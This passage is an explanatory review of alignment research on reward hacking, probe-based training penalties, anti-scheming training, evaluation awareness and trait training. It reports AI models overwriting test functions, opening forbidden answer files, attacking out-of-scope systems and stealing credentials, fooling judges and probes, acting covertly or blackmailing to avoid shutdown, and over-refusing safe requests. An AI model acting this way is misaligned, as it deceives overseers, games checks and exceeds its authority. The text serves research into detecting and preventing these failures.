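In the emergent misalignment experiments, researchers supplied the bad examples, but in reinforcement learning a model can produce its own. If the program that grades its attempts has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to write a program might overwrite the function that runs the tests so that any program passes.

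Cheating on graded tasks is common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that tamper with automated tests, sometimes while mentioning the instruction not to. A developer who notices one cheat can fix that grader, but it is harder to find out whether the model has become more willing to cheat, or to do worse things, on tasks nobody has checked.

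### From coding tasks to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks used in the company's own training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication by other researchers, reports that these models then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations too. Training on insecure code had a similar effect.

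Ordinary RLHF repaired the model's behaviour in chat but left misbehaviour in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions with tools. This can happen because the reward model scores only answers to the training prompts. If these are all chat messages, a model that behaves well in chat but badly in agentic tasks gets the same score as one that behaves well in both. The KL penalty does not help either, because this model was already misaligned when RLHF began. A developer who then tests the model only with chat questions will also miss the misbehaviour in agentic tasks.

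The replication used open models and publicly available training tasks. Cheating appeared consistently across models and settings, but severe misalignment appeared on only some of the evaluations. When a KL penalty was added to the reinforcement learning, the model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The model was more misaligned without the penalty.

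How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalised cheating from one coding problem to others much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did.

### A Claude model trained on flawed tasks

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Richard Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger experiment by Anthropic researchers, who trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew a model could cheat on. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible picture of what a real training run might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

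Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it went much further. In one, it was told it could use the real internet but must not target anything outside the test. It attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In another, modelled on an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it stole credentials and tried to fetch the answer key and take over the grader. In a third, it attacked even after reading notes from an earlier agent that had considered a similar attack and stopped for ethical reasons. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat.

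Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when no clear grader was present, or when misbehaving could not earn a high reward. Richard Qi's team found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. During the attacks, the model's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This fits what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader internally and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

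The grader therefore works much like the Python format in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, as a cue that brings out misbehaviour the usual tests miss. But a grader is harder to leave out of ordinary use, because much of what agents do involves passing tests or meeting targets, and a model could treat any of these as a grader. Richard Qi's team say the problem was very hard to detect with normal alignment evaluations. A conversational audit like those in the ten-failure study could easily give Hacker-Opus a good score.

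The checkpoint that training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the recent real incidents. Comparing the two models supports this, but they also differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of cheating from that of a long training run.

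### Asking for the cheating in advance

If developers cannot find every flawed grader, they can try to stop cheating from generalising. In inoculation prompting, they train the model on prompts that include a message eliciting the cheating, then remove the message after training. The reasoning, as for the classroom control in the insecure-code experiments, is that a model that cheats on request is only following instructions.

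Richard Qi's team, which includes MacDiarmid, recommend trying to break the graders before training, monitoring training, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any cheating that still gets through. But inoculation prompting did poorly in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of remedies. The cheating might also return when a later prompt resembles the inoculation message, which would be another case of conditional misalignment.

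### Penalising a signal inside the model

The interpretability company Goodfire published a more direct remedy in November 2026. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a probe to detect signs of cheating in the model's activations, and then reduce the reward for attempts that show them.

They tested this on Qwen3.5-9B with number puzzles, in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. A file contains the exact target, but the model is told not to open it. A correct answer on try number n earns a reward of 0.8 + 0.2/n, and failure earns nothing, so a model that opens the file gets full marks quickly.

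The researchers found a direction v for cheating in two ways. They trained a probe on the untrained model's activations as it made permitted and forbidden tool calls, and they also computed a difference of averages between honest and cheating solutions to ordinary software tasks. For each attempt i, they take the highest reading along v at any token,

M_i = max over k of v · z_(i,k)

where z_(i,k) is the activation vector at token k in layer 19. Taking the maximum means that one moment of cheating is enough to raise the score of a long attempt. The model makes 32 attempts at each puzzle, and the researchers compare each attempt with the others in its group:

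s_i = (M_i − mean(M)) / sd(M)

r′_i = r_i − λ s_i

Here r_i is the original reward, sd is the standard deviation, and r′_i is the reward that training uses. The update makes attempts with above-average r′ more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose half the attempts peek and all have the same high reading, while the other half all have the same low reading. Then s is 1 for the peeking attempts and −1 for the rest. With λ at its full value of 0.4, an attempt that peeks and succeeds at once gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while one that succeeds honestly on the second try gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Training now favours the honest solution, even though the grader scored the peeking one higher.

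λ shrinks when the original rewards within a group are nearly equal. This avoids penalties for meaningless differences between equally good attempts, but it also means that if all 32 attempts cheat and earn the same reward, the penalty disappears. The method therefore has to start before cheating becomes universal. The untrained Qwen peeked in about 15% of attempts, which left plenty of honest ones to reinforce.

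To see whether the effect carried over, the team gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles with a forbidden file containing the best move. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Training on number puzzles | Number puzzles: peeked | Number puzzles: solved honestly | Chess: peeked | Chess: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
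| Penalty from the model's own activations | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate, frozen model | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

For the last row, the probe instead used the activations of a frozen Qwen3.6-35B as it read each attempt. A penalty along a random direction did not prevent cheating, so the choice of direction mattered. Discarding attempts in which the model peeked prevented cheating in only one of three runs.

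These effects are large, and the chess result shows generalisation to a new domain. However, cheating in both domains meant opening a forbidden file, so a new kind of cheating, such as rewriting the grader, would be a harder test. In the number puzzles, the penalty kept the model from using the forbidden shortcut, but some of its honest solutions may have come from a permitted one. The target was always the lowest number in the interval, and Fel and colleagues note that a model could get full marks by learning this pattern.

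The experiment also does not show how much the probe contributed. A log of opened files would identify every peek, and the study did not test an ordinary penalty for each logged peek. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a similar case, where a probe detected cheating almost perfectly but so did a simple check of the model's output. Probes should be more useful for cheats that leave no obvious trace.

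The models were also small, roughly 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to use, but Goodfire's researchers say they don't yet know whether their results hold at that scale.

### A fault that no single example shows

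Goodfire's experiments on sycophancy are stronger evidence for using internal signals, because checking the data did not work there. DPO made the open model OLMo 3 much more likely to abandon an answer after a user objected. A judge model found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the training pairs, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. OLMo probably became more sycophantic because a large model wrote most of the preferred answers and a small, much less sycophantic model wrote the rejected ones. DPO would have taught OLMo the difference between the two models, even though hardly any single answer looked sycophantic. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

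The team instead penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction v when it ranked two answers. If s(z) is the model's preference for the better answer as a function of its activations z, the penalty is the average of

[(∇s(z) · v)(z · v)]²

where ∇s is the gradient of s. The first factor measures how much the preference would change if the activations moved along v, and the second measures how far they already extend along it. The model can still represent sycophancy, as long as this does not affect which answer it prefers.

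With this penalty, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and the average score on six benchmarks was close to the ordinary DPO model's. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering gave moderate results. Inoculation prompting and data filtering did no better than a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

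This comparison is fairer than most in this field because all the methods used the same preference data and the researchers varied the strength of each method. However, sycophancy was a known fault with its own test and direction, so the result does not show how the penalty would affect faults nobody had identified. Some other versions of the penalty failed, which suggests that the exact formula matters.

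### How a concept moves out of a probe's view

The main objection to all such methods is that training against a probe may teach a model to hide the concept from the probe. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* describes a developer penalising a bad thought that a probe detects, and the model learning to have the same thought in a form the probe cannot read. The model still misbehaves, but the probe no longer detects it. Critics call training against a probe the most forbidden technique because it ruins the tool a developer would need to check the result.

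Supporters reply that some requirements are hard to express without using model internals. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives the example of a model that behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Its answers look the same as those of a model that behaves well for better reasons, so we could distinguish the two only by examining their internals.

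How easily a model evades a probe depends partly on how the score enters the training. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and s(y) the probe's score on the activations for that text. The gradient of the average score has two parts:

∇E[s(y)] = E[s(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇s(y)]

The first part makes low-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the activations so that the same text gets a lower score, which directly trains the model to fool the probe. A training program can leave out the second part by treating each score as a fixed number, as it does with an ordinary reward.

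In the number puzzles, both versions stopped the peeking. With both parts of the gradient, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% after 150 updates, hardly better than guessing. With only the first part, it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe trained on the changed model reached 97–98% in every case, so the trained models still represented the familiar cheat. These tests used attempts written by the untrained model, so they don't measure how well a probe would detect a cheat that the trained model came up with itself.

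Fel and colleagues also explain why concepts move. Consider a model with two layers, an encoder W that turns an input x into activations and a vector w that turns the activations into a prediction. Between them, a projection P ablates the direction that encodes an unwanted feature x_u. If δ is the prediction error and W_u is the column of W that encodes the unwanted feature, gradient descent changes that column in proportion to

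−(Pw) · E[δ x_u]

As long as the feature would help with the task, the error correlates with it, so the average is not zero and the column grows along Pw, the part of w that the projection keeps. Suppose w = (0.5, 1) and P removes the first coordinate, so that Pw = (0, 1). If the average is −0.8 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step adds (0, 0.08) to the column. The concept starts to return in the second coordinate, where the model can already read it. This is the leak that kh4dien and colleagues feared in concept ablation fine-tuning, and it resembles what Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw when misalignment returned through new features.

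Goodfire replies that a developer can find the concept again by recalibrating the probe, which means retraining it on the current model. The experiments with language models support this, but the team's toy network shows a limit. When they recomputed the ablated direction every 20 steps or less often, the concept kept returning in a form that a simple probe could read. When they recomputed it at least every 10 steps, the network learned to encode the concept as a product with other features. A linear probe then found almost nothing, although the network still used the concept as much as before and a more flexible probe could read it almost perfectly. A similar nonlinear trace appeared in an image classifier. Frequent recalibration can therefore make a concept harder to read, so the developer also has to change the type of probe.

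The researchers argue that a suitable probe can detect a trace of each form of evasion they found, but acknowledge there may be others. A more basic problem is that training a new probe requires labelled examples of the concept, which a developer has for a known cheat but not for one nobody has noticed. Recalibration is therefore least useful against unseen failures.

### When training against a probe leads to evasion

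Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also found that the training method matters. They report that probes remained useful with preference training, while adding a probe penalty to the loss led models to partly evade the probes and did no better than the baselines. In both cases, new probes still detected toxicity accurately. Wehner and Fritz point out that toxicity is easy to see in a model's output, so probes should have a larger advantage with faults such as deception.

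Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used the full gradient, including the part that encourages evasion, but kept retraining the probe. They took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them to lower a harmfulness probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, the activations soon moved to its harmless side while the harmful behaviour continued. Updating the probe after every step made the models much less harmful, though they rarely refused. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is safe, but it shows that developers have little control over what a model does instead when training specifies only which activations to avoid.

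Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment and compared its method with DPO and their own. Their method computes the score on a frozen copy of the original model and uses it as a fixed reward. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct on prompts they had not used to choose between versions. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. The last column is the probability that the original probe ranks a harmful answer above a safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

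| Method | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Updated probe, full gradient | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Frozen copy, score as reward | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

Goodfire's method made the model the least harmful and kept the probe usable, but the model refused a third of the safe requests. The model trained with Libon's method was less harmful than the one trained with DPO and answered as many safe requests. It is hard to say whether Goodfire's or Libon's method is better without knowing how much over-refusal a developer can accept. When trained for longer with Goodfire's method, models began to write moralising passages or repeated refusals, which a harmfulness probe scores as excellent.

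A model can still learn to evade a monitor when training leaves out the direct gradient. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the test function. They subtracted a penalty whenever a probe or a judge model flagged an attempt to do this. They ran each experiment ten times, and most runs still ended in cheating.

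The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first found ways of cheating that the probe had never detected well, and only later did its activations shift so that the same text received a lower score. Persuasive text could mislead the judge. An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without a judge and in 29% with one. These tricks also reduced the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30 to 34 percentage points, compared with 43 for the judge used in training, so a second judge is a poor substitute for a held-out test.

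Wong and colleagues then simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. It worked better than real monitors that had been just as accurate before training, and the rewards help to explain why. Under the simulated monitor, a cheating answer earned 3.5 points but lost 3 of them nine times out of ten, so it averaged 0.8 points, less than the 1.25 or so for an honest attempt. A real monitor's mistakes are predictable, so a model can learn to cheat only where the monitor is weak and keep nearly all 3.5 points. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform once a model trains against it.

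These results look worse than Goodfire's, although both teams used a penalty on the reward. One likely reason is that Goodfire trained one of its probes on the forbidden calls themselves, while Wong's team trained its standard probe on other kinds of data. When Wong's team trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs, that probe suppressed cheating in new runs too, though the activations still shifted as much as with the standard probe. Opening a forbidden file may also be easier to detect than rewriting a test function. However, even an excellent probe can make a bad reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had a probe that could identify correct answers to similar number puzzles almost perfectly, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward.

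Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating in Wong's experiments but also produced more evasion. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations entirely, but the model could still find cheats that the probe missed. Including easier problems also reduced cheating. With no monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on a set that included easier ones, probably because the model earned more reward for honest solutions on that set.

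The team applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat task that rewarded agreement with the patient, both the improved probe and the improved judge reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, a better judge with a lower threshold cut invented facts by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe cut them by only 9. That probe detected 68% of the bad examples in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared after the model learned to cheat.

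## Covert action and broad good traits

Penalising one known way of cheating does not stop a model from finding another. Developers have therefore also tried training models on general principles, such as a rule against deception, or general traits, such as honesty, hoping that models will apply them in situations the training examples don't cover. Two OpenAI projects provide the strongest evidence that this can work, but in both, some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

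### A written rule against covert action

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. Current models have little opportunity to scheme on a large scale, so the researchers instead measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

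Researchers used deliberative alignment to train o3 and o4-mini, two models that write out their reasoning (a "chain of thought") before they act. This method teaches a model to recall a written specification and reason from it. The specification's main rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, assume that a doubtful action is forbidden, and refuse openly if it cannot do the task within the rules. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training combined imitation with reinforcement learning and included examples to prevent over-refusal.

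This training gives the model written principles, so it can in theory work out what they imply for a new case. With ordinary preference data, it has to infer the principles from examples. OpenAI reports that the trained models quoted the principles in unfamiliar environments and used them to decide what to do.

The tests were 26 out-of-distribution evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them, using different methods and with different uses of AI in mind. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in each. Few of the repairs in the ten-failure study came close to this, even on their scored benchmarks.

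The improvement was smaller on OpenAI's internal test of deception in chat, which is based on conversations representative of its production data. A deceptive model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Training reduced deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods and are not directly comparable. It also says it does not fully understand why the reduction was not larger.

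Some of the remaining failures were serious. The Decoder reports that models sometimes acted covertly while correctly citing the rule against it, or misquoted the rules to justify deception. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then trained it against covert action. The training suppressed the sabotage, but adversarial prompts brought it back. When the researchers trained a safe model further for performance alone, deceptive actions increased again and the model referred to the specification less often. A developer who adds safety training early would therefore have to repeat the tests after every later training stage.

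### When the model suspects a test

After the training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. To check whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited the reasoning partway through, which can change what a model does next because the model continues from that text. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and rarer when they added such statements.

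This shows that awareness caused some of the good behaviour, but OpenAI gives only the direction of the effect and not its share of the improvement. A simple calculation shows how much depends on that share. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a fraction p of runs, and acts covertly at a rate u in the others, the measured rate is

(1 − p)u

For o3, this rate fell by a factor of about 32. Suppose o3 originally suspected nothing in 80% of runs, so u was about 16%. If awareness explained the whole improvement, the share of unsuspecting runs would have had to fall to about 2.5%. If that share had only halved, to 40%, u would have fallen from 16% to 1%, a large and genuine improvement. In ordinary use a model rarely has reason to suspect a test, so u is the rate that matters to users.

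Editing a model's reasoning cannot settle how much awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, because the edit changes only what the model has written. If someone deletes the sentence that mentions a test, the model might still recognise the test from the scenario, and the experiment would then underestimate the effect of awareness. An added sentence about an evaluation could also remind the model to follow the rules, which would make the experiment overestimate the effect.

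Chains of thought are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. The Decoder reports that models in the study sometimes reasoned their way to the right action and then took another. They also used words in odd ways. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, but the meaning of "illusions" shifted from one passage to the next.

OpenAI found that ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities also made models more aware of being tested, so removing the anti-deception training would not remove this awareness.

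### Fifteen traits in 5% of the data

In June 2026, another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which studied training on traits instead of a single prohibition. They chose 15 traits that seemed likely to help in many situations, including being truthful, staying open to correction and shutdown (corrigibility), treating parties in a way that would still look fair if they swapped places, and considering early what could go wrong.

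A language model generated the training conversations from a description of one trait and one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. The team wanted cases where neither refusing outright nor simply helping would be enough. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, which requires a firmware update. A good answer would be to look for another solution first, or to update only a few robots that are charging, with a plan for reversing the change. Each conversation comes with criteria like these for scoring the answer.

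These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mix. A baseline model had the same starting point and computing power but trained only on the standard mix. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 out of 1 and the baseline scored 0.406.

The team then compared the models on 53 other evaluations, covering subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

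A version trained only on health conversations provides stronger evidence of generalisation. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its improvement on the general misalignment questions from the insecure-code research was smaller, from 0.840 to 0.877, and could easily be due to chance. Conversely, a model whose trait data excluded health and science still improved on tests of health and mental health.

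These results mirror emergent misalignment, where training on bad medical advice made a model misbehave in other subjects. Jagadeesh and colleagues say in a post about the study that the transfer from health surprised them at first and partly inspired the project.

The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when the team used the trait criteria, but on none when the team kept the same 5% of conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead. This rules out the explanation that the model improved only because it saw more difficult or varied prompts.

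Other evidence also supports teaching general reasons as well as examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which documents explaining why an agent should behave well improved its behaviour on held-out tests more than demonstrations alone did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes earlier work in which training on documents about misaligned AI made models misbehave more, while documents about aligned AI looked like a possible remedy. It notes that this work had not tested whether the effects last through the reasoning training of the most capable models.

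### Is there a common cause?

If one disposition caused many kinds of good behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 33 evaluations of 13 OpenAI models. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, where 1 means they ranked the models identically and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. Shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03, so the correlation, though weak, is probably real. It fell to 0.063 after the team adjusted for general capability.

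A single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation between models, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Some pairs of tests meant to measure the same fault, including two for reward hacking, did not correlate strongly.

The correlations are across finished models whose training differed in many ways, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens inside one model. The trait experiment is better evidence for a shared cause because the researchers changed the training and observed the result. But they did not identify an internal feature responsible for the improvement, whereas Wang and colleagues did identify one for emergent misalignment. The improvement could come from one general disposition or from several habits, such as admitting uncertainty, that happen to help on many tests.

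### How much of the gain was refusal?

The trait-trained model refused more often than the baseline: 23.9% compared with 13.2% on a set of alignment evaluations, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. To see whether refusals explained its better scores, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

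However, seven of these 20 evaluations measured the trained traits themselves. Their average gain was 0.199, compared with 0.061 for the other 13. The table shows some of the individual results, where higher scores mean better behaviour.

| Evaluation | Refusals: baseline | Refusals: trait-trained | Score where both answered: baseline | Score where both answered: trait-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
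| Truthfulness (a trained trait) | 2.1% | 3.2% | 0.377 | 0.544 |
| Impossible programming tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.145 | 0.364 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% | 8.5% | 0.338 | 0.417 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |

Refusals became rarer on impossible programming tasks, so they cannot explain the improvement there. Excluding refusals removed almost all of the improvement on the anti-scheming evaluation from the earlier work with Apollo Research. The same was true for deception in the chain of thought.

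This comparison would understate the trained model's improvement if the model refused exactly those tasks on which the baseline had deceived someone, because it leaves those tasks out. Refusing openly is also correct under the earlier study's specification when a model cannot proceed honestly. Still, a model that avoids deception by declining a task has learned something less useful than one that completes it honestly.

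Jagadeesh and colleagues found no loss of capability. The trait-trained model scored 7.1 points higher than the baseline on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. These gains are slightly puzzling, because none of the traits is mainly about programming. The error bars for the main results reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so some of the difference between the two models may come from chance variation in training rather than from the traits. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the helpfulness control model had a similar training run and showed no significant gain.

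### Real conversations and pressure to misbehave

Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real conversations, which a model is less likely to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. Training against covert action also produced a smaller improvement on realistic chats. Awareness of being tested could explain both results, but so could a difference in difficulty or less room for improvement on ordinary conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out awareness.

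The researchers also tried to push the models back towards bad behaviour. A prompt to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models about equally. So the training made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it ignore instructions in general.

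Fine-tuning on bad medical advice was a stronger test. In the table, each figure is the drop in score after this harmful training.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

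The trait-trained model still learned to give worse medical advice, but its other behaviour deteriorated much less than the comparison model's. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, whereas the trait-trained model had completed a full run, mostly on standard data. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a long run of any kind might make good behaviour harder to undo. Repeating the experiment with their usual baseline would show how much the traits contributed.

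### Reading suspicion that the model does not write down

Both projects need a way to measure awareness that does not depend on the chain of thought. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one developed at Anthropic. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation vector in a few paragraphs of text, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone has to interpret.

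It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation vector h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average squared error

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and ordinary gradient descent improves the reconstructor. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

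The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The team kept them readable by first training both parts on text summaries and then penalising drift during reinforcement learning. But the descriptions often contain false details. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage did not mention. General themes were more reliable, especially when they recurred over several tokens, so the researchers treat a description as a lead to check by other means.

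One such lead concerned a covert action during training. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its written output gave no reason, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it. Someone reading only the chain of thought would have missed this apparent motive.

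To measure Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description for any of them referred to a test. In ordinary programming sessions with Claude Code, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Using this as a rough noise level, they found awareness above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

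Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the team also checked whether the measure changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several differences were within the noise. They also used steering vectors from Anthropic's safety assessment of Opus 4.6, computed by contrasting a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that did not. On six evaluations, adding these vectors raised measured awareness and subtracting them lowered it.

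The measure is better for comparisons than for absolute levels. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, the measure detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion. The percentage also depends on the number of tokens sampled, since more tokens give more chances of a positive result.

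Suppressing awareness could check safety training in a way that editing a chain of thought cannot. In Anthropic's assessment, researchers subtracted the vectors at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness even before steering. On the other three, both written and unspoken signs of awareness declined steadily as steering strength increased.

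These figures show that steering can suppress awareness, but they do not give the resulting change in misbehaviour, which developers need to know. The most useful experiment would suppress awareness in a model before and after training against covert action. If the trained model still misbehaved less, that improvement would not depend on recognising the test. The experiment would also need random vectors of the same strength as a control, because strong steering can change behaviour for unrelated reasons.

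### A model that failed its tests before release

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had abandoned the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The new model did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking with the user. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

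These are close to the faults that both OpenAI projects set out to reduce, the first a year earlier and the second three months earlier. The decision is evidence that OpenAI's overall training did not fix them in its newest model. It doesn't show that either method failed, because the reports don't specify what training GPT-6.1 Astra received. The reports also give no rates, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the model with o3, whose rate was 13% before training and 0.4% after.

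One likely difficulty is that useful agents need to be persistent. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to balance persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. Rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks could easily teach it to work around a restriction instead of stopping to ask, much as further training for performance weakened the earlier protection against covert action.

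GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, had such problems too. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the alignment section to say which evaluations it had built after training, and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

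## Steering many concepts

Steering may work well for refusal but fail for most other concepts, and an experiment on one fault cannot show how common such failures are. Several teams have therefore steered models towards hundreds of concepts, one at a time, and run the same tests for each. Few of these concepts relate to safety, but the experiments compare targeted edits, fine-tuning and prompting more fairly than most studies of single faults do.

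### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on two of Google's chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE features, using short descriptions of the features written by a language model. A concept could be a landmark, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or something technical, such as code with syntax errors. The methods that needed training data learned each concept from at most 144 examples, half of which contained it.

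Each method then had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions that did not mention it. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

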